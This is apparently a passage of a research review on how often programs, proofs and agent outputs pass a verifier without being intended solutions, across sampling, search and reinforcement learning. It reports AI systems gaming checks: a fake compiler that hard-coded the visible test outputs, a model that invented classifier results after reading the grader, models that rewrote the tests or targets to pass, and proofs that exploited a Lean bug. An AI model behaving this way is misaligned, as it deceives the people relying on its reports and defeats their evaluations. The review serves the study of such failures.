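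Many studies that sample on a much larger scale count every right answer as a success. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) drew up to 10,000 samples per problem. On a benchmark of competition mathematics, a model with 160 million parameters gave a right answer to 0.27% of problems with one sample, and at least one right answer to 57% with 10,000. Such a small model is unlikely to have worked out more than half of these problems. Some of its right answers were probably lucky guesses, which an answer checker accepts and which become more likely with more samples.

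### Programs that passed the original tests

In 2024, Stroebl and colleagues studied the same effect in programs. Their verifier was the original HumanEval test suite, and they labelled an accepted program as unintended if it failed the much larger suite in HumanEval+. They used at least 200 samples per task for each model. The more attempts a search needed, the more likely its accepted program was to be wrong. They attribute this to the split between easy and hard tasks. The increase was steep for Llama 3.1 70B but gradual for the Code Llama and Command models, and they found no intuitive reason for the difference.

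The larger test suite settled in advance some decisions about correctness that might otherwise have been made in hindsight. One Code Llama program, meant to sort a list of number words, dropped repeated words. It passed the original tests but failed the added ones. In other cases the label is debatable. On one task, some programs failed because they raised an error on an empty list instead of returning an empty list, and Stroebl and colleagues acknowledge that HumanEval tasks are often ambiguous about such cases.

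They also ran the experiment on MBPP, another benchmark of short Python tasks. They removed 28 tasks because, for every model, all the programs that passed the original tests failed the added ones. The main cause of these failures was a fault in the code that compared large numbers, so the removal was reasonable. But the same rule would also discard a task if every model's passing programs relied on a loophole in the original tests, and such tasks matter most for measuring the unintended share.

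Stroebl and colleagues also estimated each model's ceiling, the accuracy of its accepted programs with unlimited samples. For many of the weaker models, the ceiling was below the accuracy of a single sample from GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, so no amount of sampling with the same tests could make them match it. The ceiling is less certain for the weakest models because the estimate leaves out tasks on which no program passed. Command Light still had many such tasks after 1,000 samples on each.

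A search that can stop and return nothing may do better with few samples. Stroebl and colleagues scored each correct program as 1 and each wrong program that passed as −C. Another attempt is then worthwhile only while the chance that a newly accepted program is wrong stays below 1/(1 + C), which is 20% when C is 4. The best number of attempts was at most 5 for all four models they plotted, even though there was no penalty for making more attempts. When C was high enough, the best number was zero.

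The threshold applies to the programs accepted on the latest attempt, not to the search as a whole. Even when 10% of accepted programs across all tasks are unintended solutions, the share among those accepted on the last attempt can be half. Deciding when to stop therefore requires the rate for late successes, which Rao and colleagues measured, while deciding whether to trust the search's output requires the overall share.

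### Ranking with a learned scorer

*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) tested a search that ranks its candidates. The test used a toy programming language with six instructions: add 1, subtract 1, double, triple, negate and square. Each of the 60 tasks had a hidden program of four instructions. A candidate's true quality was the fraction of eight test inputs on which it gave the right output.

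The learned scorer was a simple regression model trained on 1,000 random programs for each task. It predicted a program's quality from its length, its instructions and its pairs of neighbouring instructions, without running it. With one sample, average true quality was 0.079. Selecting the best of n candidates with an execution check raised true quality steadily, to 0.831 at n = 2,048. When the learned scorer was used instead, the learned score kept rising, but true quality peaked near n = 512 and fell to 0.104 at n = 2,048.

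The curve for the execution check could not have fallen, because the same eight inputs were used both to choose the program and to grade it. A program that was right on those inputs and wrong on all others would count as perfect. The experiment is good evidence about the learned scorer, but it does not measure how many unintended solutions the execution check accepted.

Reddy M and Karmakar then ran a larger version with ten instructions and about 10 billion possible programs, after preregistering their predictions. They expected a weak scorer's choices to get worse at high n, but the choices levelled off. True quality was 0.191 at n = 256 and 0.184 at n = 4,096, a difference that could be due to chance. A stronger scorer's choices were still improving at n = 4,096, where their true quality reached 0.357. Both scorers fell further behind the execution check as n grew, though this is a much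 milder problem than a decline in the quality of their choices.

They also tried language models as judges. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote solutions to MBPP tasks, and both Haiku and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the solutions without running them. Haiku's choices achieved 84% of the quality available from choosing by running the tests when there were 2 candidates, and 73% when there were 32. Sonnet's figure fell from 86% to 82%, which could be chance. These percentages can fall even if the chosen programs improve, because the best available program improves too.

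Reddy M and Karmakar asked a model to write subtly wrong code that would fool the judge, but it mostly wrote correct code. When they instead searched 32 ordinary candidates for the one that Haiku overrated most, Haiku's score exceeded the true score by 0.53 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. They conclude that selection produces this overrating without any deceptive intent. The 0.53 figure is a worst case because they found those programs using the true scores, which an ordinary search would not have.

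Brown and colleagues also found a plateau with real models. They sampled answers to competition mathematics problems from Llama 3 8B and chose among them by majority vote or with learned scorers. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, the share of problems with at least one right answer rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. Over the same range, the share for which the chosen answer was right rose from 40.5% to 41.4% with the selection method that improved most.

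### Sound proofs of weak specifications

The most consistent result, seen with both answer checkers and test suites, is that solutions found after many failed attempts are more likely to be unintended. There is less evidence that the overall share of unintended solutions rises with more sampling. Among proof-checker studies, that evidence is limited to a few models on the newer half of LiveFMBench, where the models could tamper with the specification. None of these experiments combined a sound proof checker with a weak specification that the model couldn't change, then counted how many unintended solutions passed as the number of samples grew.

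One likely reason is that researchers tend to treat proof checkers as infallible. Stroebl and colleagues, in their survey of verifiers, classify proof checkers as "oracle" verifiers, which never accept a wrong solution, and test suites as imperfect ones. Brown and colleagues sampled up to 10,000 proofs for each of 130 formal theorem statements and counted every proof that Lean accepted as a success. That count is correct as long as no formal statement is easier than the problem it came from.

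Rates of unintended solutions measured with test suites are not a safe substitute for rates measured with a proof checker. A proof checker rejects many of the programs that Stroebl and colleagues labelled as wrong, because it covers the inputs that the original tests left out. But it also requires a proof, and a program that exploits a loophole in the specification is often easier to prove than the intended solution. The program that returns an empty list needs almost no proof, while a real sort needs several loop invariants. A model may therefore fail to prove most of its real sorts but succeed with every empty-list program, which would make the share of unintended solutions on that task higher than it would be with a test suite that had the same gap.

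The materials for the missing experiment already exist. Silva and colleagues have identified thousands of weak Dafny specifications, and the Rust tasks in *VerusEval* come with reference contracts. A researcher could remove one clause from each reference contract, lock the weaker version, draw a few hundred samples per task, and use the full contract to label every program that passes. Counts of intended and unintended programs for each task would show how the unintended share changes with the number of samples, and how much of any rise comes from hard tasks that are solved only after many samples.

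## What happens when the search space grows or the search runs longer?

A larger search space contains new candidates, and a longer search can build on its earlier attempts. Unlike drawing more independent samples, either change can alter the share of unintended solutions on a single task, even if the search returns the first accepted candidate.

Most of the evidence again comes from test suites. One program synthesis study used a full logical specification instead, and it helps explain the other evidence.

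### Program repair in larger spaces

*An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation* (Long and Rinard, 2016) compared 16 search spaces for two program repair tools, SPR and Prophet. Each tool lists the statements most likely to contain the fault and tries small edits to them until the program passes every test. Typical edits tighten an `if` condition or replace one variable with another. Both tools search the same spaces but try the edits in a different order. SPR orders them by hand-written rules, while Prophet uses a model trained on past human fixes.

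The search spaces differ in how many statements a tool may edit (100, 200, 300 or 2,000) and in what edits it may make. Without extensions, the tools can only write conditions that test whether a variable does or does not equal a constant. One extension adds "less than", "greater than" and comparisons between two variables. Another allows small arithmetic expressions in place of a variable or constant. The standard setting is 200 statements with neither extension.

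Long and Rinard generated all 16 spaces for 69 real faults in eight open-source programs. For 24 of the faults, at least one space contained a correct patch. They ran both tools on these 24 faults in every space, with a 12-hour limit per run, and judged for themselves whether the accepted patches were correct. The correct patches were all small and matched the developers' fixes, so hindsight was unlikely to have much effect on these judgments.

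Few of the accepted patches were correct. At the standard setting, SPR found 2,558 accepted patches for the 11 faults outside the PHP interpreter, of which 8 were correct. For the 13 PHP faults it found 197, of which 15 were correct. PHP's test suite has 8,471 tests, while no other program has more than 773. Across all the search spaces, wrong patches typically outnumbered correct ones by hundreds or even a thousand to one outside PHP, and by tens to one in PHP.

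Outside PHP, a tool that picked among accepted patches at random would almost always be wrong, so a great deal depends on the order in which it tries them. This table classifies the first patch that passed the tests for each of the 24 faults:

| Tool and space | Faults with a correct patch in the space | First patch correct | First patch wrong | No patch in 12 hours | Unintended share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
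| SPR, smallest | 16 | 9 | 10 | 5 | 53% |
| SPR, standard | 19 | 11 | 10 | 3 | 48% |
| SPR, largest | 24 | 7 | 9 | 8 | 56% |
| Prophet, smallest | 16 | 12 | 7 | 5 | 37% |
| Prophet, standard | 19 | 15 | 7 | 2 | 32% |
| Prophet, largest | 24 | 6 | 11 | 7 | 65% |

The largest space contained a correct patch for every one of the 24 faults, but Prophet repaired only 6 of them correctly, down from 15. Neither tool did better in any larger space than in the standard one.

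Long and Rinard give two reasons why a larger search space can keep the tool from finding the correct patch. The space takes longer to test, so the tool may run out of time first. It also contains more wrong patches that pass the tests, and one of these may come up first and block the correct patch.

Prophet's results in the intermediate search spaces show the effects of blocking and timeouts separately. Allowing richer conditions while keeping to 200 statements lowered correct repairs from 15 to 11 and raised wrong ones from 7 to 11. The number of faults with no patch stayed at 2, so the loss came from blocking, and the unintended share of repairs rose from 32% to 50%. Allowing 2,000 statements with neither extension also lowered correct repairs to 11, but wrong ones stayed at 7. This loss came from timeouts, and a longer limit might have turned those runs into either kind of repair.

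Richer conditions probably do more damage because they offer more ways to single out the failing test. Outside PHP, they increased the number of Prophet's accepted patches from 2,564 to 10,968, while the number of correct ones fell from 7 to 6. SPR's accepted patches increased similarly, but its numbers of correct and incorrect first patches did not change. So extra wrong patches matter only if the tool tries them before the correct one.

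A developer who reads past the first patch still gets fewer correct repairs from the larger space. Suppose a developer reads up to ten of Prophet's patches for each fault and stops at a correct one. The developer would read 84 patches in total to get correct repairs for 16 faults in the standard space, but 91 patches to get correct repairs for 8 faults in the largest.

These numbers are small, and the runs left out the 45 faults with no correct patch in any space. Every accepted patch for those faults is unintended, so wherever the tools find one, the unintended share across all 69 faults must be higher than in these runs. How that share would change with the size of the space is unknown.

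### Richer grammars

Padhi, Millstein and colleagues (2019), in *Overfitting in Synthesis*, studied the same problem with a much stricter verifier. In syntax-guided synthesis, a tool receives a logical specification and a grammar that defines which expressions it may use. In each round, the tools they tested propose a candidate that fits all the examples collected so far. The search succeeds only when a checker proves that the candidate meets the specification for every input. If the candidate fails, the checker returns a counterexample, which the tool adds to its examples for the next round.

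Padhi and colleagues measure a grammar's expressiveness by the number of different functions that it can express. They call a candidate spurious if it fits the examples but violates the specification. For a set of examples Z, a grammar's *potential for overfitting*, Ω, is the number of spurious expressions it contains. They prove that if grammar E₁ is contained in grammar E₂, then

Ω(E₁, Z) ≤ Ω(E₂, Z).

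This holds because every spurious expression in the smaller grammar is also in the larger one. Suppose the goal is a function that doubles its input, and the only example is that 2 should give 4. If expressions can use only x and addition, x + x is the only one that fits, so Ω is 0. Adding multiplication to the grammar allows x·x, which also turns 2 into 4 but turns 3 into 9, so Ω becomes 1. A second example, that 3 should give 6, rules out x·x and brings Ω back to 0.

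The theorem is about the number of spurious expressions, not their share. A larger grammar can also add correct expressions (with the constant 2, the grammar could also express 2·x), and the inequality still holds if the number of spurious expressions stays the same. Another of their theorems is more worrying for anyone who relies on tests. For any fixed number of examples smaller than the number of possible inputs, a sufficiently expressive grammar has some problem on which a spurious expression fits all the examples, however carefully someone chooses them.

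The paper works through a benchmark problem called fib_19. A short program starts with x = 0 and y = m, where m lies between 0 and n. Each pass through its loop adds 1 to x and, once x exceeds m, adds 1 to y as well. The loop stops when x reaches n. The synthesis tool LoopInvGen has to find a loop invariant strong enough to prove that y then equals n. Padhi and colleagues gave it six grammars, each containing the one before:

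| Grammar | What it adds | Rounds | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equalities | = | no solution | – |
| Intervals | <, ≤, >, ≥ | 19 | 0.32 s |
| Octagons | addition and subtraction | 57 | 2.49 s |
| Polyhedra | multiplication by a constant | 57 | 2.48 s |
| Polynomials | multiplication of variables | 76 | 55.3 s |
| Peano | arbitrary integer arithmetic | 88 | 68.0 s |

With both Polyhedra and Peano, LoopInvGen found the same invariant, which requires n ≥ y, y ≥ x, and either y = m or both x ≥ m and x ≥ y. The invariant needs only comparisons, so the Intervals grammar could already express it. On this problem, the arithmetic in the larger grammars only gave the tool more ways to fit the examples by accident. Before finding the invariant with Peano, it tried an expression that included the condition x²y > 1, which has no obvious connection to the loop.

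None of these spurious candidates was an unintended solution, because the checker tested each one against the full specification and rejected it. If the specification had been only the examples, as in a test suite, the search would have accepted the first candidate that fitted them. With the examples collected after 50 rounds, the Intervals search would already have had the right invariant, while the Peano search would have kept producing wrong ones for another 38 rounds. When a candidate is wrong, LoopInvGen only has to run another round, whereas Prophet, which checks patches against a test suite, would give the wrong patch to the developer.

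Larger grammars slowed the search mainly because there was more space to search, rather than because of overfitting. Padhi and colleagues ran LoopInvGen on 180 problems and compared pairs of successful runs on the same problem. The run with the richer grammar was slower in 65% of pairs. Of these slower runs, 67% took the same number of rounds as the run they were paired with, so the extra time went on searching a larger space, and 27% took more rounds. The repair tools also missed correct patches, sometimes because they ran out of time and sometimes because they found a wrong patch first.

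Their remedy is to run several copies of a tool in parallel, with grammars of increasing size, and return the first solution. This reduced failures for all five tools they tested. It suits a full specification, because any solution that a small grammar produces is then correct. With the loose sorting contract, the copy with the smallest grammar would probably finish first by returning the empty list.

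### Searching the same space more thoroughly

*Oversearching and Layered Search in Empirical Learning* (Quinlan and Cameron-Jones, 1995) reports an early experiment on search strength. It varied how thoroughly a program searched for classification rules that fit labelled examples. On many of the real-world datasets tested, a more extensive search produced less accurate predictions, an effect the paper calls *oversearching*. A rule's score on the training data served as the verifier, in place of a proof checker or test suite, and accuracy on new data showed whether the rule was any good.

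A wider search is more likely to find a rule that fits by luck. Suppose a worthless rule applies to five training examples and has an even chance of being right about each one. It gets all five right one time in 32. If such rules succeed or fail independently, a search that tries 10 of them has a 27% chance of finding at least one that gets all five right, and a search that tries 100 has a 96% chance.

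Quinlan and Cameron-Jones proposed a layered search, which starts as a greedy search and widens step by step until it meets a stopping criterion. Its rules were often more accurate than those from either a greedy search or a moderately wide one.

Janssen and Fürnkranz (2008) found in *A Re-Evaluation of the Over-Searching Phenomenon in Inductive Rule Learning* that the effect is not general. They pointed out that the 1995 study had used only one scoring formula and no truly exhaustive search. They tested nine formulas on 22 datasets and varied the beam size (the number of partial rules the search keeps at each step) from one up to an exhaustive search.

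Wider search improved accuracy with some formulas, such as precision, the fraction of a rule's covered examples that belong to the right class. It reduced accuracy with more complex formulas, including one that weighs the two kinds of error differently. In the clearest examples of each trend, average accuracy changed by less than two percentage points. Formulas that worked well in a narrow search usually gained nothing from a wide one, but they could still be the better choice. Janssen and Fürnkranz's example of a formula that steadily declined was more accurate at every beam size than their example of one that steadily improved.

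The direction of the dose-response curve therefore depended on the scorer. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (Dalal, 2026) reports a similar result for beam search with language models. With the same model and algorithm, changing only the scorer could move the best beam width from one end of the range to the other. The paper identifies the scorer's signal-to-noise ratio as the deciding factor.

Many searches that end in a pass/fail test suite score intermediate candidates by the fraction of tests they pass. A lucky or contrived candidate can then displace a better one.

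### Longer searches by coding agents

Coding agents, language models that write, run and revise code over many steps, search in this way. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave them 30 large programming tasks, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. Each task has a written description and two test suites. The visible tests check one feature at a time, and the agent can run them any number of times. The withheld tests combine the same features. In a database task, for instance, the visible tests check joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a withheld test may do both in one query.

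The main measurement is Δ, the difference between the percentage of visible tests and the percentage of withheld tests that a program passes. Δ averages over tests and does not classify whole programs as intended or unintended, so it does not measure the share of programs that are unintended solutions.

Zhao and colleagues used three agents: OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and the open-source OpenCode, which they ran with several models. They combined these with three search strategies. AIDE keeps a tree of program versions and expands the most promising one. Linear repeatedly revises a single version and returns the last. Autoresearch also works on a single line of revisions, but keeps the version with the best visible score.

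The typical gap at each step, calculated as the average of the middle half of runs, never fell to zero for any agent. OpenCode had the largest typical gap for most of the search. Codex and Claude Code started with smaller gaps, which grew in the later steps. The 90th percentile, which marks the cutoff for the worst tenth of runs, stayed high throughout and often rose. The typical gap grew with longer search under the AIDE and Linear strategies but stayed flatter under Autoresearch.

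No strategy was consistently safer, though. Codex had its largest gap with Autoresearch, and OpenCode had its largest with AIDE. Claude Code's gap was about 43 to 48 points with all three strategies.

The gap can grow even as the program improves. If a search raises a program's score from 50% to 100% on the visible tests and from 40% to 60% on the withheld ones, the gap grows from 10 points to 40. Some increase over the course of a search is built into the measure, because the gap can never exceed the visible score and is therefore zero for a program that passes no tests. This limit cannot explain increases that came after the visible score had levelled off.

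In one run, further search did harm. The task was to write a C compiler, and the search had produced a real one of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the withheld ones. Codex also wrote a 2,900-line program containing a table of the visible test programs and their correct outputs, which it had obtained by running them through an existing compiler. This fake compiler passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the withheld ones. AIDE selected it over the real compiler because it had the higher visible score.

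An earlier study by the same group, which Zhao and colleagues reproduce in an appendix, comes closer to a dose-response curve. Agents tried to speed up 43 kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. The verifier was a benchmark that timed each kernel on its own, and the agents could see its results. The withheld measurement was the speed of training a whole model that used the kernel. The percentage of tasks with a faster kernel exceeded the percentage with faster training by 26.4 points after 10 steps and by 57.8 points after 100 steps.

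These are percentages of all the tasks, not of the tasks with a faster kernel, so they could rise just because the agents sped up more kernels. If 46% of tasks had a faster kernel after 10 steps and all of them did after 100, the unintended share of those tasks would have been about 58% both times. Some of the failures may also be harmless. If a kernel accounts for 1% of training time, making it twice as fast cuts that time by half a percent, which a noisy measurement could easily miss.

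### Larger tasks and thinner tests

The gap in *SpecBench* also grew with the size of the task, measured by the number of lines in a reference program. For every tenfold increase in size, the gap's 90th percentile rose by about 27 points. The largest gap was 21 points among tasks of under 10,000 lines and 100 points among those of over 25,000. But size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

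Task size is also not a measure of optimizer strength, because a larger task does not make the search any stronger. But the tests cover larger programs less thoroughly. The short tasks average 53 visible tests for 5,100 lines, or about 10 per thousand lines, while the long ones average 54 for 45,600 lines, or about 1.2 per thousand. The trend with size may therefore be mostly due to weaker specifications. Small test suites also add noise, since one of the long tasks has only 11 withheld tests, each worth 9 points.

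### Incompetence or exploitation?

The gap that Zhao and colleagues call "reward hacking" can be large even when an agent exploits nothing. Suppose every feature passes its own visible test but has a 10% chance of failing when combined with others. A withheld test that uses five features will then pass only 59% of the time (0.9⁵), so ordinary bugs alone produce a 41-point gap.

Their inspection of the programs suggests that such bugs are the main cause. Deliberate exploits like the fake compiler were rare. More often, an agent had written features separately, without the shared structure they needed to work together. One database program passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the withheld ones because its grouping code could not find columns from a joined table. The trend with model capability fits this explanation. Models with higher scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, had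 smaller gaps. Nearly all the models did well on the visible tests, but the weaker ones fell behind on the withheld tests.

A flawed program that passes its tests is still an unintended solution when the flaw comes from incompetence, but the cause of the flaw helps predict what a stronger search will do. More steps give an agent time to fix ordinary bugs, if it gets feedback that reveals them, but also time to find exploits.

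A compiler that no search had optimized against the visible tests gives a rough idea of how much of the gap comes from the tests themselves. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote this 186,000-line compiler under continuous human supervision, and the compiler passed a standard suite of more than 900 C programs. On the *SpecBench* compiler task, it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the withheld ones, a gap of 14.5 points that gaming the visible tests cannot explain. Almost all of this gap came from invalid programs that the compiler should have rejected, which the standard suite never tests. The median gap for agents using AIDE on the same task was 55 points.

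Zhao and colleagues also added tests of combined features to the visible suite and left the withheld suite unchanged. If agents had been neglecting combinations only because nothing rewarded them, the gap should have shrunk. It fell from 35 points to 9 on one database task, but grew by 25 points on the C compiler task. On several other tasks it barely changed, which suggests that the agents could not get the combinations right even with tests to guide them.

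## What happens when a model is trained against the verifier?

Each step of reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to make accepted candidates more likely, whereas drawing more samples or running an agent for longer leaves the model unchanged. Training can therefore increase q, the probability that a single sample on a given task is an unintended solution, while repeated sampling leaves q fixed.

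### How training changes the mix

A simple model shows how this can happen on one task. Suppose that intended solutions, unintended solutions and rejected candidates each have an adjustable score, and that the probability of each outcome is proportional to the exponential of its score. The basic rule of reinforcement learning, called policy gradient, changes each score in proportion to

probability × (reward − average reward).

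In the easy sorting task, 30% of samples are real sorts and 1% return the empty list. An accepted program earns a reward of 1, so the average reward is 0.31. The score for real sorts rises at a rate of 0.30 × 0.69 = 0.207, and the score for the empty list rises at only 0.01 × 0.69 = 0.007, so the gap between them widens. By the time the verifier accepts 99% of samples, the unintended share of accepted samples has fallen from 3.2% to 0.2%. On the hard task, where unintended solutions start out ten times as common as intended ones, the same rule raises the unintended share from 91% to 99.9%.

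A real language model uses one network for all tasks rather than keeping a separate score for each, so what it learns on one task affects the others. If training rewards trivial programs on tasks with weak contracts, the model may start writing them for tasks it has never seen. Extra sampling on one task cannot affect another in this way.

Loopholes can also give a task more influence over training. A common algorithm, GRPO, compares the candidates for each task with one another, so it learns nothing from a group that all pass or all fail. If each candidate passes with probability r, a group of K candidates is informative with probability

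1 − r^K − (1 − r)^K.

If a model solves a task once in 1,000 attempts, less than 1% of groups of eight attempts are informative. If the contract also has a loophole that the model finds in 20% of attempts, 83% of groups are informative. The hard tasks that the model learns most from at first may therefore be the ones with loopholes.

### A model trained on Dafny contracts

Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion parameters, using a proof checker as the verifier. For each task, the model received a programming problem in English and a Dafny contract, and had to write the program. The 618 training tasks and 265 held-out tasks were all adapted from APPS, a collection of programming problems.

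A program received a reward of 1 if Dafny verified it and 0.1 if it compiled but failed verification. The reward was 0 if the model changed the contract or used certain commands that switch off verification. This blocked the most obvious kinds of tampering, but the contracts could still be weak.

Tan later repeated the experiment on filtered tasks. The table gives the average reward as a percentage:

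| Tasks | Training step | Training score | Held-out score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | – | 2.2% |
| Original | 430 | 59.5% | 58.1% |
| Original | 500 | 75.2% | 53.9% |
| Filtered | 0 | – | 0.3% |
| Filtered | 120 | 19.7% | 24.7% |
| Filtered | 150 | 9.0% | 9.7% |

Because these scores include partial credit, they can exceed the percentage of programs verified. A held-out score of 58.1% means that Dafny verified between 53.4% and 58.1% of the programs, up from at most 2.2% before training.

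To find out where the improvement came from, Tan examined the model's answers to five held-out tasks, logged at each checkpoint. In one task, about packing cowbells, the only postcondition was that the result must not be negative. The model's whole program was `result := 0;`, which Dafny correctly verified. In another, about the area of a farm, the contract included a helper function that computed the answer, and the model called it.

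The cowbell program is clearly an unintended solution, but the farm program is harder to classify. It returns the right area for every input, so it would satisfy anyone who needs the area. Tan counts it as a loophole because the task was supposed to make the model work out the calculation itself. A study that counts unintended solutions should report such cases separately, since including them could change the result considerably.

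The answers to these five tasks also became short and repetitive as training went on, which suggests that the model had settled on a few simple templates. The thesis shows that a model trained against a proof checker exploited weak contracts, but five tasks out of 265 are too few to show how common unintended solutions were at any step, or how their share changed with training. Tan defines a "hack rate" as the fraction of verified programs that alter the contract or bypass verification, but neither loophole would count towards it, because both programs leave the contract unchanged.

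The fall in the held-out score from 58.1% to 53.9% does not show a growing use of loopholes either. The same kind of verifier produced both the training and held-out scores, so the gap between them measures how well the model's success carries over to new tasks. A model that exploited a loophole in every training and held-out contract would have no gap. The fall could also be partly due to chance, since 58.1% was the best of about 100 measurements, each with one program per task.

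For the second experiment, Tan used a stronger language model, Claude Opus 4.5, to rate how faithful each contract was, how much of the solution it gave away and how difficult the task was. Filtering on these ratings kept 1,149 of the 2,334 Dafny tasks in a larger benchmark, but only 196 of the 677 tasks from APPS, which supplied the tasks for the first experiment.

Scores were much lower on the filtered tasks, but the difference does not measure how much of the original score came from loopholes, because the filter also removed easy tasks and Tan changed the answer format. The score later fell from 24.7% to 9.7%. The training score fell as well, so this was not ordinary overfitting. Both final scores are close to 10%, which is what a model would get by writing programs that always compile and never verify. In the first run, Tan had already seen the model drift towards programs that merely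 compile, so the partial credit for compiling may itself have become a loophole. In the summary, Tan treats 9.7% as the share of tasks verified, but the true share could be anywhere from zero to 9.7%.

In a third experiment, a 30-billion-parameter model could make up to four attempts at each task and saw Dafny's error messages after each failure. By the end of training, it produced verified programs for 31.1% of held-out tasks. The reward for success shrank by a quarter with each extra attempt, so a program that verified on the fourth try earned 0.42. This discount can favour loopholes, because a trivial program that verifies at once earns more than a real solution that needs three repairs. Tan did not separate the effect of the discount from that of the larger model or the extra attempts.

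### Proofs that Lean never checked

In *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025) trained two models to write Lean proofs, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 671 billion. During reinforcement learning, a proof earned a reward of 1 if Lean accepted it and 0 otherwise. The larger model solved 49 of the 658 problems in PutnamBench, which are formalized from a university mathematics competition. To the researchers' surprise, the smaller model solved 13 problems that the larger one had not when the smaller model wrote proofs without reasoning first.

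They presented this as a skill discovered through reinforcement learning, and noted that the smaller model often used an unusual technique for handling the sizes of finite sets. They printed two of its proofs as examples, but neither was valid. Both relied on a bug in Lean's front end, which reads a proof and passes it to the kernel. The front end could sometimes drop a theorem before the kernel checked it, without the usual warning that the proof was incomplete. The problem statements were not at fault. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) count at least three such proofs, these two and one from miniF2F, a set of 488 formalized problems mostly from school-level mathematics. Lean's developers have since fixed the bug.

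Lean users found the faulty proofs within a day or so of the model's release and discussed them in *DeepSeek-Prover V2* (Jiang, 2025), a thread on the Lean community's forum. One user noticed that the two printed proofs did not seem to establish anything difficult. Others reran them in the version of Lean that Ren and colleagues had used and confirmed that they were incomplete. A text search of the published miniF2F solutions for a command that both proofs used then found the third. Rute (2025), who took part in the discussion, pointed out that the unusual technique was also a way to trigger the bug.

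These proofs were rare on miniF2F. Ren and colleagues reported solving 439 of its problems, so one faulty proof is about 0.2% of their solutions. On PutnamBench, at least 15% of the 13 extra solutions were false if they include the two printed proofs, as the paper implies. The users could not check the others at the time because DeepSeek had not published them. The higher rate fits the pattern seen with repeated sampling, where solutions to problems that are hard to solve honestly are more likely to be unintended.

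It is less clear whether reinforcement learning taught the model to exploit the bug. One forum user suggested that the model had learned to use the command to hide errors earlier in a proof. Another user, replying to a similar suggestion, said that a model needs to write such a command only once for training to reward it. Rute was surprised that the model had not used the trick more often, since the trick could seemingly be used to prove anything. Comparing how often the model used it before and after training would help answer this.

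Training could plausibly have reinforced the trick. The faulty miniF2F proof was for a problem in the half of the benchmark that Ren and colleagues used for training. Before reinforcement learning, they repeatedly added accepted proofs to the training data. This false proof may have been among them, in which case the model would have learned from it as a correct example.

Zhu (2025) also found a miniF2F problem whose Lean statement was wrong, and reported that the same model, DeepSeek-Prover-V2, had proved it by deriving a contradiction. Another prover, Kimina, had not solved it. Zhu suggested that reinforcement learning may have taught DeepSeek's model to recognize such errors, but one problem is too little evidence to tell.

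### Comparisons outside proof checking

Two studies compare models with different amounts or kinds of training, but they check the models' work with grading scripts and test programs instead of proof checkers. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models multistep computing tasks, such as searching logs and speeding up programs. The models could use shortcuts that Thaman had not deliberately planted. One task was to train a classifier and report its accuracy. A model read the script that would check its submission, then made up plausible results and submitted an empty file in place of the classifier.

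Software labelled each run by applying fixed rules to a log of the model's actions. Thaman checked 50 flagged runs and 50 unflagged runs by hand and found three false alarms and no missed exploits.

DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero provide the most useful comparison because they share an architecture and initial training. DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on example answers and R1-Zero with reinforcement learning. V3 used an exploit in 0.6% of runs (95% confidence interval 0.1–2.6%) and R1-Zero in 13.9% (10.0–18.5%). R1-Zero had the higher rate in all four groups of tasks. On harder versions of the tasks, the rates rose to 3.9% for V3 and 22.3% for R1-Zero.

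Thaman describes this as an observational comparison, because the two models' later training also differed in other ways. The comparison has only two data points, with no measurements during training. Two Claude models were also trained with reinforcement learning but exploited nothing on the standard tasks, so the effect probably depends on what developers reward and what other training they combine with it.

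The exact percentages deserve some caution because they don't fit the reported sample size. Thaman describes at most roughly 70 observations per model in each group of tasks, so a single exploit would be at least 1.4%, but V3's reported rates for the four groups range from 0.4% to 0.8%. The percentages are also not unintended shares, because they are shares of all runs rather than of accepted solutions, and some exploits led to correct answers.

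Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, had more control over training. In their task, a model must combine numbers to reach a target, such as making 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10, using each number once. The model can edit both the file containing the problem and the file containing the test program, so it can pass by changing the target or by rewriting the test to always succeed. Software checks the answer against the original problem, so the labels are exact. These unintended solutions come from tampering, as with the altered C programs in LiveFMBench.

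When Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models with reinforcement learning alone, two learned to cheat and the other six improved at the arithmetic. They then trained models on 15,599 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini before reinforcement learning. They had kept only solutions that passed the test program, about 1.2% of which had passed by cheating.

After this preparation, the models still hardly ever cheated, but cheating rose sharply in several of them within about 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the same model that Tan used, eventually cheated on 96% of problems when it always chose its most likely next word, and on 85% with more varied sampling. It also became worse at solving the problems without cheating. Llama 3.1 8B's cheating rate stayed near zero throughout.

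In a control experiment, Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheating examples from the preparation data for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and then ran the same reinforcement learning. Cheating stayed near zero, and the model solved about 78% of the problems honestly. The amount of reinforcement learning therefore cannot predict the share of unintended solutions by itself. That share also depends on how likely the model is to cheat when reinforcement learning starts, as the simple model of policy gradient suggests.

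A further experiment varied the proportion of cheating examples among 2,000 solutions. Three smaller models began cheating later when the proportion was 5% than when it was 10% or 20%. The final cheating rate was also lower at 5% for two of them, but it reached about 80% for the third at all three proportions.

Cheating also spread to tasks the models weren't trained on. Khalifa and colleagues tested three of the models on HumanEval, showing them up to three tests per problem. Among programs that passed these tests, the share that copied the expected answers or returned a fixed value rose from 3% before any of this training to 38% afterwards for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. For Qwen3-8B, the share was still 3% after the preparation stage, then rose to 17% after reinforcement learning.

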